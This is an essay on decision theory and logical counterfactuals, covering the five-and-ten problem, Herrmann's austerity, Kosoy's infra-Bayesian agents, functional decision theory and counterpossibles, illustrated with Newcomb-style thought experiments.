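Desirability is thus a conditional expectation. The formula would be undefined if P(A) were zero, but the framework gives every proposition except the impossible one a positive probability, and it assigns no desirability to the impossible one.

An example from Herrmann shows how this differs from Savage's approach. Herrmann would rather receive a billion dollars than have fine weather next week. But he prefers the proposition "there will be a nuclear war or fine weather" to "there will be a nuclear war or I will receive a billion dollars". The billion dollars is so unlikely that if he learned the second proposition was true, he would expect war. In Savage's framework, a coin toss or some other state determines whether the war happens, so the act with the better prize is always better.

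The Jeffrey–Bolker framework does not include a rule for choosing between acts. Evidential decision theory adds the rule that the agent should choose the act with the highest desirability, but others, including the philosopher James Joyce, have built causal theories in the same framework. Accepting the framework therefore does not settle Newcomb's problem or XOR blackmail.

### Five and ten with a credence of 0.3

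Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she will take the five and is certain that each bill is worth its face value.

| Proposition | P | v | U = v / P |
|---|---|---|---|
| I take the five | 0.3 | 1.5 | 5 |
| I take the ten | 0.7 | 7 | 10 |
| I take one of the two bills | 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The ten has the higher desirability, so an evidential agent takes it. She does not have to imagine a world she considers impossible, because she thinks she might take either bill. This holds even if she knows her own program, as long as she has not worked out what it returns. Herrmann builds the model from worlds that the agent cannot rule out, including some that a better logician could rule out.

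The table also shows why conditional expectations do better here than material conditionals. The material conditional "If I take the ten, I get nothing" is true whenever she takes the five, so she gives it a probability of 0.3. If she became 99% sure of taking the five, that probability would rise to 0.99. The desirability of the ten would still be 10, because it depends only on worlds where she takes the ten.

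A proof of the spurious conditional would be more damaging. If she were certain both that taking the ten yields nothing and that it yields $10, she would have to conclude that she will not take it. The proof would remove the ten from the comparison without lowering its value.

### When the credence reaches 1

Once she is certain of taking the five, P and v are both zero for "I take the ten", and the formula gives 0 / 0. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, taking the ten is now the impossible proposition, which is not in her ranking. Taking the five is the only act left, with a desirability of 5, so she takes it.

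Herrmann accepts that an act with probability zero "would not even count as an act", and that an agent who is certain what she will do has no decision to make. He replies that a rational agent becomes certain by deliberating. On his account, she regards a set of alternatives as fully under her control if, for each one, she might learn something that would make it the best and make her certain to take it. In his main example, the Titan Hyperion will fight Apollo unless a prophet tells him that Apollo's sister will join the battle, so the probability that Hyperion will not fight is the probability that he will hear this.

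By this test, the agent in the table is not really deliberating. She is certain that the ten is worth more, and nothing she could learn would change that. If she knew that she was rational, she would already be certain of taking the ten. Her credence of 0.3 in taking the five needs some other explanation.

One could supply it by supposing that the ten might be forged, and so worthless. Say there is a 0.4 chance of this and a 0.75 chance that she will check the bill before choosing. She takes the five only if she finds a forgery, which has probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. The ten now has a desirability of 6 / 0.7, or about 8.57, since she might unknowingly take a forgery. This agent has control in Herrmann's sense, because learning that the ten is forged would make her certain to take the five.

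A rational agent who knows that she is rational therefore becomes certain that she will choose the best act. But Herrmann cites the philosopher Frederic Schick, who argued in 1979 that an agent who knows her own rule for choosing can foresee her choice, whether or not the rule is rational. If she is certain that she always takes the smaller bill, she expects to take the five, has nothing to compare it with, and takes it, which confirms her expectation. She cannot recover by conditioning on new evidence, because conditioning never raises a probability of zero. She might go on taking the five forever, the kind of mistake that Demski later counted against one form of evidential decision theory.

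Austerity therefore removes the question of what taking the ten would have led to, but it does not guarantee a good choice. Herrmann's account of control describes how a rational agent's beliefs about her acts should change, but not how an agent whose beliefs are bad could find that out.

### Can she do what she is certain she won't?

Philosophers disagree about whether a deliberating agent should assign probabilities to her own acts. Isaac Levi argued that she should not. He reasoned that if she knows she is rational, she will give every act except the best a probability of zero and stop regarding those acts as available. The advice to choose the best available act would then exclude nothing. Herrmann accepts much of this reasoning, at least for the moment of choice, but rejects Levi's solution because it leaves the agent's own acts out of her picture of the world.

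Joyce thinks an agent can be certain she won't do something and still regard it as available. Her evidence about what she will do depends on what she decides, so it would change if she changed her mind. Alan Hájek similarly argues that someone who is certain of choosing the red wine is still able to choose the white. Herrmann objects that Joyce and Hájek give the agent a power she is certain she will never use. This violates austerity, since it adds something to the model that makes no difference to what she expects to happen.

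Joyce's view would be more useful to the agent who is certain she will take the five, because she could still consider taking the ten. But she would also need an estimate of what taking the ten would bring, and she can no longer get one from her beliefs about what will happen.

Herrmann admits that his view has a drawback. On his view, the agent can deliberate, learning things and changing her probabilities, but she could never really have done otherwise. He borrows Levi's term and says that perhaps we can see ourselves only as "rational automata".

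### Regret as a lesson for next time

A commenter on the 2025 post suggested that austerity has a "weird relationship with counterfactuals". A co-author called this a feature and argued that many apparent counterfactuals are really about future choices. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one containing $100 and the other nothing, and learns after each choice what was in both. If she says "I should have entered room B", the useful part of her thought may be that room B is a better choice next time. The co-author conceded that this cannot explain some uses of counterfactuals.

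Herrmann applies the same idea to judging other people. If a friend makes a bad move in a board game, telling her that she should have played differently can mean pointing out a fact she overlooked, so that she will play better in future. This reading avoids the nonrealist's difficulty with criticising an agent whose action is already known. It works less well for someone who took the five while knowing everything relevant about the bills, since that person overlooked no fact.

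The explanation also requires the agent to think she might choose differently next time. If she is certain that she will always take the five, her model also leaves out the possibility of taking the ten tomorrow, so she cannot apply the lesson.

Another commenter worried about counterfactual mugging and the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and suspected that an austere agent would get at most $1,000 the first time she faced the transparent boxes, then learn to adopt a more updateless theory. This seems right for an evidential agent who thinks the predictor might be wrong. On seeing a full box, she expects $1,001,000 from taking both and $1,000,000 from taking one, so she takes both. A good predictor foresees this and usually leaves the box empty. Repetition might teach her to change, but that doesn't help in a counterfactual mugging that happens only once.

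### Conditional probability as the basic notion

A third commenter objected that an event can have probability zero and still be possible. A physical constant might take any of infinitely many values, and each exact value might have probability zero, yet one of them is the true one. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, proves that under every assignment of probabilities, uncountably many genuine possibilities receive a probability of zero, an infinitesimal or vague probability, or no probability at all. He concludes that the ratio P(A & B) / P(B) is not an adequate account of conditional probability.

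Easwaran writes in *Conditional Probabilities* that Hájek and others take conditional probability as the basic notion, rather than defining it as the ratio P(A and B)/P(B). On this view, the ratio at best agrees with the conditional probability and at worst is sometimes wrong. This allows a probability to be conditional on an event with probability zero.

Demski proposed using this idea for decisions in his comments on Taylor's 2020 post. An agent that is certain of taking the five could still believe that, given that it takes the ten, it gets $10. It would then take the ten, so its certainty would be false. An agent that understood this about itself could not be certain of taking the five. It could be certain of taking the ten, because the five would still look worse. Demski claimed that an evidential procedure of this kind could avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge.

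The proposal works only if the agent's conditional probabilities are the right ones, and the usual rule does not ensure this. The rule says that

P(A & B) = P(B | A) × P(A).

If P(A) is zero, both sides are zero whatever value P(B | A) has. An agent certain that it will take the five could therefore expect nothing from taking the ten without breaking the rule, and it would go on taking the five. Bets don't rule this out either, because the Dutch book in *Dutch-Booking CDT* costs an agent nothing when the act has probability zero.

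The agent could instead keep the expectation it had before it became certain. In the table, the ten has a desirability of 10 at every credence below 1, so 10 is the natural value to keep. But this method fails for Soares and Fallenstein's agent, which would keep a misleadingly low value for the best action because taking it is a sign of cosmic-ray damage.

An agent could also estimate an action's payoff from past experience with similar choices, but an agent that has always taken the five has no experience of taking the ten. A model of how payoffs depend on actions would supply the missing values, but the agent would then rely on that model for its counterfactuals, and someone would still have to explain how the agent got a good model.

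Taking conditional probability as basic doesn't settle which belief Taylor's robot should give up. The robot knows that its program is A and that A returns X. To assign probabilities given that it takes Y, it must stop holding one of these beliefs fixed. It can suppose that it has a different program, as in Taylor's policy-dependent source code, or that A returns Y, which is the logical counterfactual that realists want a theory to evaluate.

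## Agents that learn how outcomes depend on their policy

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who applies learning theory to AI alignment, thinks an agent can learn how payoffs depend on its choices, even though it is part of the world it is learning about. In the comments on Taylor's 2020 post, she wrote that she considered the problem of counterfactuals essentially solved by quasi-Bayesianism, which she now calls infra-Bayesianism. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, she said this approach basically solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar puzzles.

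### Beliefs that leave things open

A Bayesian agent spreads its belief over hypotheses, each of which assigns an exact probability to everything that could happen. The usual learning guarantees hold only if one of these hypotheses is true. An agent inside the world is unlikely to have a true hypothesis, because the world contains the agent itself and perhaps a predictor large enough to simulate the agent.

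Kosoy's hypotheses can describe only part of the world. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the agent believes only that every odd-numbered bit is 0. No single probability distribution expresses just this belief, since each one also assigns probabilities to the even-numbered bits. The set of all distributions under which the odd-numbered bits are 0 does express it. Kosoy represents such beliefs with credal sets, which are nonempty sets of distributions that are closed (they contain their limits) and convex (they contain every mixture of their members).

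A hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(π) to each policy π. The agent values a policy by its worst case,

v_h(π) = the minimum of E_P[U] over all distributions P in h(π),

where E_P[U] is the average utility under P. It then chooses the policy with the highest value.

One reader worried that an agent that always prepares for the worst possible world would do crazy things. Proponents answer that the agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. It has many hypotheses and gives them ordinary probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on, so the overall value of a policy π is Σ wᵢ × v_hᵢ(π), where v_hᵢ(π) is the policy's value under hypothesis hᵢ. For example, one hypothesis might limit the chance that the agent will have a stroke in the next few seconds, and the agent can learn that this limit holds.

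### Infinite reward for a false prediction

The agent in Newcomb's problem cannot simulate the predictor, so it leaves the prediction open. If it does only this, it wrongly takes both boxes. The opaque box might be empty whatever the agent does, so the worst case is $0 for taking only that box and $1,000 for taking both. The agent also has to represent that the prediction matches its choice.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who developed the theory with her, do this with a fiction they call Nirvana. For each policy, they include an environment whose predictor expects that policy. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it receives infinite reward.

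| The agent takes | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Any finite sum is worse than an infinite one, so the worst case for each policy is one in which the predictor is right. Because the agent looks only at worst cases, it takes one box and doesn't try for the infinite reward.

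A commenter pointed out that an evidential agent that gives no probability to false predictions would reason in the same way. A proponent agreed about Newcomb's problem but said that the two agents differ in counterfactual mugging. There, the infra-Bayesian agent compares two policies for heads before the toss:

| Policy for heads | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
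|---|---|---|---|
| pay $10 | ½ × (−10) + ½ × 1,000,000 = $499,995 | infinite | $499,995 |
| refuse | infinite | $0 | $0 |

The agent plans to pay, and Kosoy and Appel changed how it updates so that it still pays after seeing heads. A Bayesian agent discards the possibilities that an observation rules out and rescales the rest. An infra-Bayesian agent also keeps the value of the discarded possibilities as a constant, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. If the predictor expected payment, tails was worth ½ × $1,000,000 = $500,000. After heads, paying is therefore worth ½ × (−$10) + $500,000 = $499,995, while refusing is still worth $0 in its worst case. The agent then rescales these values, but paying remains the better option.

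This removes the conflict between earlier and later choices, but it doesn't explain why an agent that has seen heads should care about the $500,000, which it will never receive. Kosoy and Appel include the constant so that the later choice agrees with the earlier plan. Someone who thinks the agent should refuse would reject the rule.

The agent also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail. If the predictor is wrong about the agent, the agent might receive the letter and then act against the prediction, which makes the average reward infinite. Only accurate predictions therefore affect the worst case, and when the prediction is accurate, a policy of paying only increases the average loss.

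Taylor's robot faces the same kind of problem. Kosoy told Taylor that the robot's source code is more or less equivalent to the predictor in Newcomb's problem, because a robot that learns it runs program A also learns that A's output matches its action. Taylor thought the two approaches were similar, with her robot imagining that it reads different code under each policy and Kosoy's agent imagining that a predictor makes different predictions.

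### When a false prediction never comes to light

The infinite reward works only if a false prediction has some chance of being exposed. Kosoy and Appel call the corresponding condition pseudocausality, which requires that what happens not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising.

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem breaks this condition if the predictor is perfect, because she may leave the large box empty on account of what the agent would do on seeing it full. The following table gives the worst case for each policy, first with a perfect predictor and then with one who errs 1% of the time:

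| If the box is empty | If the box is full | Worst case, perfect predictor | Worst case, 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one | take one | $0 | $990,000 |
| take one | take both | $0 | $10,010 |
| take both | take one | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| take both | take both | $1,000 | $11,000 |

When the predictor is perfect, the worst case for the third policy is that she expects the agent to take both boxes whatever it sees, so she leaves the large box empty. The agent then takes both, as she expected. It would have proved her wrong by taking only the large box if that box were full, but the agent never sees a full box. The third policy therefore ties with always taking both boxes, and the agent has no reason to prefer the one that would earn $1,000,000.

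With a 1% error rate, the agent sometimes sees a full box even when the predictor expects it to take both boxes. Every mismatch then has some chance of an infinite reward, so only accurate expectations affect the worst case. The third policy is therefore best, and the same is true for any small error rate above zero. Kosoy's remark to Taylor that her approach behaves like updateless decision theory in all Newcomb-like situations therefore needs a qualification.

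One repair is to give an exposed mistake an infinitely small probability instead of zero. Another is to drop the infinite reward and list, for each policy, the distributions that could result. Appel and Kosoy proved that one can translate between the two formulations.

Appel and Kosoy's theory also requires that changes to the agent's behaviour in the very distant future have little effect on what happens now. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, the predictor may look 100 rounds ahead, but she may not require the agent to take one box forever as a condition for filling the box. Without this requirement, Appel and Kosoy could not prove that a best policy exists.

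### What a learner can guarantee

So far, the agent has known that the predictor is accurate. An agent in the world would have to learn this, and the main argument for Kosoy's approach is that she can prove results about such learning. The basic guarantee applies when the environment satisfies one of the agent's hypotheses, which can be incomplete descriptions of it. If the agent cares enough about the future, it will eventually do at least as well as the best it could guarantee if it knew that this hypothesis was true.

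The guarantee requires a learnable set of hypotheses, and Kosoy thinks something like the absence of irreversible traps is enough to make a set learnable. For example, suppose the agent has finitely many hypotheses, and its life consists of separate episodes that don't affect one another. It can then choose a hypothesis for each episode, follow the policy that hypothesis recommends, and gradually favour the hypotheses whose policies earn the most reward.

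Later work gives more exact results for repeated choices of this kind, which learning theorists call bandit problems. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, her master's thesis, introduced a version in which each option, or arm, has an unknown credal set of outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe it as a game. An adversary first picks a hypothesis h* from a set that the learner knows. In each round, the learner picks an arm x, the adversary picks any distribution in h*(x), and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. Let V* be the highest worst-case reward that any arm has under h*. The learner's regret over T rounds is

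R = T × V* − the learner's expected total reward.

Newcomb's problem fits this game if the arms are policies. Suppose, using Demski's stakes, that the small box holds $1 and the big box holds $10 when full. The agent picks the probability x of taking only the big box, and the predictor reads x. Let y be 1 if the big box is full and 0 if it is empty. The agent takes the big box either way, so its average payoff is 10y + (1 − x). One hypothesis is that y averages x, as it would with a perfect predictor. The average payoff is then 1 + 9x, and the best policy is always to take one box, for $10. Another hypothesis is that the big box is full half the time whatever the agent does. The average payoff is then 6 − x, and the best policy is always to take both boxes, for $6.

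It matters that the arms are policies rather than single acts. Aryal and colleagues note that, in earlier work on Newcomb-like problems, agents that learn a value for each act were shown to be unable to settle on a policy unless every act taken under that policy is the best response to it. If such an agent always takes one box, that box is full, and taking both would bring $11 instead of $10. The agent therefore cannot settle on taking one box, although this is the best policy.

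According to Kosoy and Pathak, the 2024 work gave a learner whose regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T for a large class of these problems. Over a million rounds, the total regret is about 1,000 times some constant, and the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The 2024 work did not establish how much computation the learner needs. Kosoy and Pathak describe a learner that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

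They introduce it through a simpler algorithm that keeps a region of possible average outcomes for each arm. The learner plays the same arm for a block of n rounds.

1. If the region contains no outcome for some arm, the learner plays that arm to find out more.
2. Otherwise, it finds the worst outcome in the region for each arm and plays the arm whose worst outcome is best.
3. After the block, it averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the region, it enlarges the region to include it.

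The region starts small, so the learner's worst cases are at first too favourable. The learner therefore tries arms that may do worse than expected, and it enlarges the region when they do, which it needs to do only about log n times. Longer blocks give more accurate averages but make each mistake last longer. The best block length gives a regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds, or 10,000 times a constant over a million rounds. The full algorithm reduces this to about √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no learner can improve on √T in general.

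The assumptions are narrow. Arms and outcomes are points in a ball, which may have many dimensions, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connect the arm with the average outcome, and a technical condition rules out cases where the solutions touch the ball only at its edge. The small Newcomb's problem above satisfies these assumptions. Every round also offers the same options, so no choice does lasting damage. Kosoy and Pathak show that several slight generalisations are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

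### Counterfactuals under another name?

One forum critic called the infinite reward a purely artificial intervention and said that "all this trick does is give you back what you put in". The agent takes one box because someone arranged for only accurate predictions to count. Appel later gave the device a better motivation. An imaginary state of maximum reward appears without anyone adding it if one starts with a hypothesis about the whole world, including the agent, and conditions on the agent having a certain policy. He also noted that this resembles playing chicken with the universe, since an act that the agent is certain it won't take looks infinitely good.

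The infinite reward is not essential, because the agent can work directly with Kosoy's map from policies to credal sets. But this map itself contains policy counterfactuals, since it includes a prediction for every policy and the agent follows only one. Taylor had made the same point to Demski about models that map policies to expected observations.

Kosoy removes the need to decide which of these predictions are true. In Demski's repeated Newcomb's problem, the market had to price the act not taken, and no observation could correct that price. Kosoy's learner never sets such a price. If it has the hypothesis that always taking both boxes brings $11, it can follow that policy, receive $1 and discard the hypothesis.

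Several maps may fit everything the learner has seen and still disagree about policies it no longer follows. The regret bound holds for every map in the learner's set that the environment obeys. If one of these maps guaranteed far more than the learner was earning, the learner would already have tried the policy that map recommends. Kosoy writes that "the decisive role is played by the most optimistic hypothesis". Kosoy and Pathak make a similar point about outcomes that h* allows but the adversary never uses. The learner does not need to find out about these outcomes and may never do so.

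The regret Kosoy and Pathak use fits this view because it compares the learner only with what h* guarantees. Many studies of bandits instead compare the learner with the best fixed arm in hindsight. In Newcomb's problem, that could mean calculating what the agent would have received by taking both boxes on rounds when it took one, with the boxes' contents unchanged.

A realist could reply that this guarantee, V*, is a claim about policies the learner may never follow. The theorem assumes that some h* constrains the outcome of every arm, including arms nobody plays, and a strict nonrealist would deny that the world contains such a constraint. But the assumption is about the environment, and its cases are all consistent, so nobody has to imagine that a program returned something it didn't. The agent also doesn't need to know h* to benefit from the theorem.

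Learning does not help in a counterfactual mugging that happens only once, because experience cannot correct the agent's map from policies to outcomes. The agent pays if this map connects paying on heads with the prize on tails, and refuses otherwise. In this case the critic is right that the answer comes from what the designer put in.

### Does learning explain Troll Bridge?

Demski and Kosoy discussed a related worry in the comments on Demski's 2021 essay. Demski had argued that solving Troll Bridge meaningfully requires an agent that respects logic, and that infra-Bayesian agents don't respect it. Kosoy asked for a specific scenario in which this would cause an agent to fail.

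Demski answered that an agent respects logic if it gives probability one to whatever it can prove and zero to whatever it can refute, at least for proofs of limited length. He thought it unclear how to pose an interesting version of Troll Bridge for an agent without this property, but he did not claim that such an agent would do badly. The obvious translation for an ordinary learning agent is a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses only as an experiment. Demski thought this too unlike the original, in which the agent decides not to cross because of a proof.

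He found it plausible that infra-Bayesian agents would handle Troll Bridge well because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that kept them from crossing. But their success would not identify the mistake in the proof. He expected a highly capable learning agent to use logical reasoning internally, even if its learning algorithm contained no logic, and one could then ask how that reasoning avoids the mistake. He thought the question important for anyone interested in counterfactual reasoning, though he did not claim that AI alignment probably depends on the answer. Kosoy suggested studying Troll Bridge in an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but did not know what would result.

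They also disagreed about the purpose of a theory of rationality. Kosoy asked why an agent should care that imaginary traders could exploit its beliefs if its environment offers no such trades. She thinks standards for belief should come from success in action. Demski accepted this as a weakness of Dutch book arguments, but he valued them because they lead to rules that seem attractive for other reasons. By Kosoy's standard, an agent that reliably crosses the bridge has solved the problem. Demski also wants to know which step the agent should reject in the argument against crossing, and a regret bound doesn't identify that step.

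### How close this is to a working agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they call the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. It handles single-step problems with finitely many outcomes. They tested it on the small Newcomb's problem with a predictor of accuracy α. Always taking one box earns 10α dollars on average and always taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose the better policy throughout.

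This is weak evidence for Kosoy's claim, because they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they acknowledge that this left it nothing to learn. They also say that an evidential agent would take one box too, though in their view for the wrong reason.

Their other experiments show a tradeoff in worst-case reasoning. In one, the arm that gave a reward more often could also bring a loss of 1,000 in risky worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent left open whether its world was risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, it suffered this loss at a rate of 4%, compared with 65% for a Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure that its world was safe. A Bayesian agent with accurate starting beliefs did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate starting beliefs.

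The regret of Aryal and colleagues' agent also grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The learner that Kosoy and Pathak describe does much better but relies on their linear assumptions. Neither can plan over many steps in a world where its actions have lasting effects, as a general agent would have to.

In her exchange with Demski, Kosoy said that even ordinary Bayesian theory has efficient learners with proven guarantees only for limited sets of hypotheses, such as environments with a small number of states. Some rich sets, such as all short programs that run within a fixed polynomial time, are provably too hard to learn efficiently. She hoped that a useful set lies in between and thought the success of deep learning was evidence that one exists, but she could only speculate about what it looks like.

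## The realist case and the replies to it

One can imagine Taylor's robot taking Y by supposing either that it has a different program or that its actual program returns Y. Realists think an agent sometimes has to suppose that its actual program returns something other than what it does, and their most developed argument for this comes from functional decision theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the idea that separate things can depend on the same calculation, which they call subjunctive dependence. For example, two accurate calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. In XOR blackmail, the letter depends on the agent's decision in this way, but the termites don't.

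An accurate prediction depends on the agent's decision function much as a calculator's display depends on the sum. So when an agent imagines acting differently, it should change everything that depends on its function's output, and nothing else. On this view, a causal agent changes too little because it holds the prediction fixed, and an evidential agent changes too much because it preserves every correlation, including coincidental ones.

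### Imagining a different function

An agent might avoid impossible suppositions by imagining that it decides with a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent whose actual function, d, goes through a list of other functions, works out how well the agent would do with each, and copies the best. They argue that this doesn't help in Newcomb's problem. The predictor has predicted d, so the agent can't just imagine having another function f. It has to imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like f, which is impossible if d behaves differently.

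This argument is weaker against policy-dependent source code, where the past can differ too. If the agent had been built with f, the predictor would have examined f and could have predicted it correctly without contradiction.

The realist has a better case when the agent's twin has a separate origin. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently develop the same decision theory. Suppose a member of each species plays the twin prisoner's dilemma. If one player imagines having a different program and traces the difference back to its own programmers, nothing changes for the other species. Defecting then seems to yield 11, because the other player still cooperates. A functional agent supposes that the shared function returns "defect", which changes both players at once. To get the same answer, Taylor's agent would have to imagine both of two unconnected histories going differently,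 and she gives no rule that requires this. Her earlier nonrealist view avoids this problem, since believing the two players match is enough to favour cooperating.

### What a realist theory would have to supply

Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operation, written true(φ), that adjusts an agent's probabilities to represent a scenario in which the logical statement φ holds. If V is the payoff and F is the output of the agent's decision function on its present beliefs and observations, the agent would take the action a with the highest value of

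E(V | true(F = a)).

They admit that it isn't clear how to define this operation, so they fall back on a ready-made graph of what depends on what. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from F to the agent's act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of the box. To suppose that F is "take both", the agent sets F to that value and recalculates only what lies downstream. In the smoking lesion problem, no arrow runs from F to the cancer, so the agent smokes if it enjoys smoking.

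A general version of the operation would have to keep contradictions from spreading and change only what depends on the supposition. Ordinary arithmetic does neither. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, subtracting the true sum from both sides would give 0 = 1, from which any statement follows. Changing the axioms of arithmetic could restore consistency, but it would alter far more than one sum.

An agent can largely meet both demands by supposing only what it doesn't know to be false. Someone who has never factored 4,187 can suppose that it is prime and conclude, without running into a contradiction, that 50 people could not share 4,187 coins equally. Once they find that 4,187 is 53 × 79, they have to drop the supposition.

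Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar case to argue that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. But nobody knows which, so the example supports Taylor's account equally well. Their other example, Fermat's last theorem, is harder for her account to explain, because mathematicians have proved the theorem and can still say that elliptic curves would have different properties if it were false. However, they established that link in the 1980s, while the theorem was still open. The realist needs a method for finding such links when the answer is already known.

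### How far semantics helps

Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, doubts that functional decision theory usually needs counterpossibles. It is impossible for the agent's algorithm to return a different output if "my decision algorithm" refers to the same function in every imagined situation, but possible if the phrase refers to whatever function the agent has in each situation, as Schwarz suggested. Kocurek, who is a causal decision theorist, thinks this looser reading is arguably enough to give the verdicts that functional theorists want in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem.

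The strict reading matters only to an agent that is certain which function it runs and stays certain while supposing a different output. Kocurek suggests that years of therapy or invasive brain scans might put a person in this position, and an artificial agent that reads its own code might be in it from the start. But he notes that the strict reading violates a condition from Daniel Nolan's work on impossible worlds, under which any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. If an agent accepts this condition and supposes "my function returns Y", it would first consider worlds in which it runs a different function.

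Kocurek thinks the problem can be solved for agents that do need counterpossibles. Some philosophers rank impossible worlds by their similarity to ours, some draw causal graphs that include mathematical facts, and some reinterpret the words of the supposition. One worry about all of these approaches is that they might produce inconsistent probabilities. If the robot imagines that A both returns X and does not return X, it assigns probability 1 to each half, but the probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1.

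Kocurek answers by distinguishing the robot's "not" from the theorist's. In the imagined situation, the robot accepts both "A returns X" and "A does not return X". The theorist's negation of a sentence is true only when that sentence isn't true, so the theorist gives "A returns X" probability 1 and its negation probability 0. These probabilities add up to 1, and the contradiction occurs only in the robot's language.

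This keeps the probabilities coherent but doesn't tell the robot what payoff to expect from returning Y. To find that out, Kocurek would have the agent consider alternative interpretations of its words, each paired with a world, find the pairs that make the supposition true, and see what else is true in them. He calls this "not a complete theory" because there are vastly many interpretations and context determines which are reasonable. If the robot reads "A" as the name of some program that returns Y, it is imagining a different program, as Taylor and Leong propose. If it reinterprets "returns" instead, it still needs a reason to expect one payoff rather than another.

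Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents could learn which rankings or graphs lead to the best outcomes in typical situations. That might work well, but it would make usefulness the test of a counterfactual, which is closer to Leong's view than to realism.

### Options the agent won't take

The simplest argument for realism is that an agent can't compare its options without facts about the ones it won't take. For example, an evidential agent that is certain it will take the five has nothing to compare that option with.

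The usual reply is that an agent is uncertain what it will do until it acts, and that this uncertainty is enough for it to compare its actions. Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic-ray agent shows that this uncertainty isn't always enough. The agent is slightly uncertain what it will do, but it still avoids the best action because it expects to take that action only if cosmic rays have damaged it. Taylor's nonrealist agent would do the same if it held these beliefs, because her rule gives it no reason to reject them.

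This case supports using counterfactuals of some kind, but not necessarily logical ones. A causal agent takes the best action because it imagines changing its action while everything earlier stays the same, so one could reject logical counterfactuals and keep ordinary causal ones.

Doing this can lead to bad decisions when the world contains predictors. In Death in Damascus, Death perfectly predicts where people will be and goes there to collect them. An agent in Damascus can stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and it values survival at $1,000,000. Someone offers it a truly random coin for $1. Letting the coin decide gives it a half chance of escaping Death, so the coin is worth nearly $500,000. A functional agent buys the coin, but a causal agent declines it. If the causal agent thinks it is about equally likely to go to either city, it thinks the same of Death, and it imagines changing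 its own location without changing Death's. Staying therefore already seems to give it a half chance of survival.

Policy-dependent source code keeps a different kind of ordinary counterfactual, about which program the agent would have had, and handles both problems well. An agent whose policy is to take the best action almost always does so undamaged, and one whose policy is to toss the coin escapes Death half the time. These suppositions are consistent, since programs of each kind could exist. So the reply works against the realist's examples, provided that the agent doesn't draw wild conclusions about its world from having an unusual program, as Demski feared it would.

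### Predictions about cases that never arise

A second argument concerns predictors who correctly predict what an agent would do in situations that never arise. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has written a program that will publish damaging information, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it starts. She is a perfect predictor, and she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Causal and evidential agents would pay, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, so she blackmails them. A functional agent would refuse, so she doesn't blackmail it.

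The blackmailer has correctly predicted that the functional agent would refuse, so the agent never receives her letter. A realist can argue that if there is no fact about what would have happened, nothing makes her prediction correct. This is a difficulty for Taylor, who counts a claim as meaningful only if the agent could find it to be false. But Taylor argues in reply to Demski that what a program returns on an input it never receives is an ordinary logical fact. That reply also applies here, because the blackmailer can make her prediction just by running the program on her letter.

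The agent's problem is harder if the letter arrives. Under functional decision theory, it doesn't treat the letter's arrival as settled. It uses the letter only to identify the output it varies, namely what its function returns on receiving the letter. If that output is "pay", the letter always comes and the agent loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", the letter comes only when the blackmailer makes a mistake. If she makes mistakes 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, so the agent refuses even with the letter in its hand. It would pay if she made mistakes more than 0.1% of the time.

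Taylor's nonrealist agent takes the letter as given. If the blackmailer is perfect, the letter guarantees that the agent will pay, so refusing implies a contradiction. The optimism about contradictions that protects her linear-logic agent would make the nonrealist agent refuse, because a fortune also follows from a contradiction. But the same optimism would cost it money in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. There, a full box guarantees that the agent will take only that box, so taking both implies a contradiction and again seems to lead to a fortune. The agent would take both, so the predictor would leave the box empty.

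The functional agent does well in both cases because each supposition leads to a definite outcome, an unsent letter or an empty box, rather than a contradiction. This is the best evidence realists have against nonrealism. It is weaker evidence against choosing a whole policy in advance, which gives the same answers by comparing programs that pay with programs that refuse.

### Do the proposals bring counterfactuals back?

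The broadest argument for realism is that everyone who tries to do without counterfactuals ends up using them:

- Taylor's nonrealist accepts facts about what a program returns on inputs it never receives.
- Her linear-logic agent can prove what each action would yield, including the one it won't take.
- Policy-dependent source code requires an account of which program the agent would have had under each policy.
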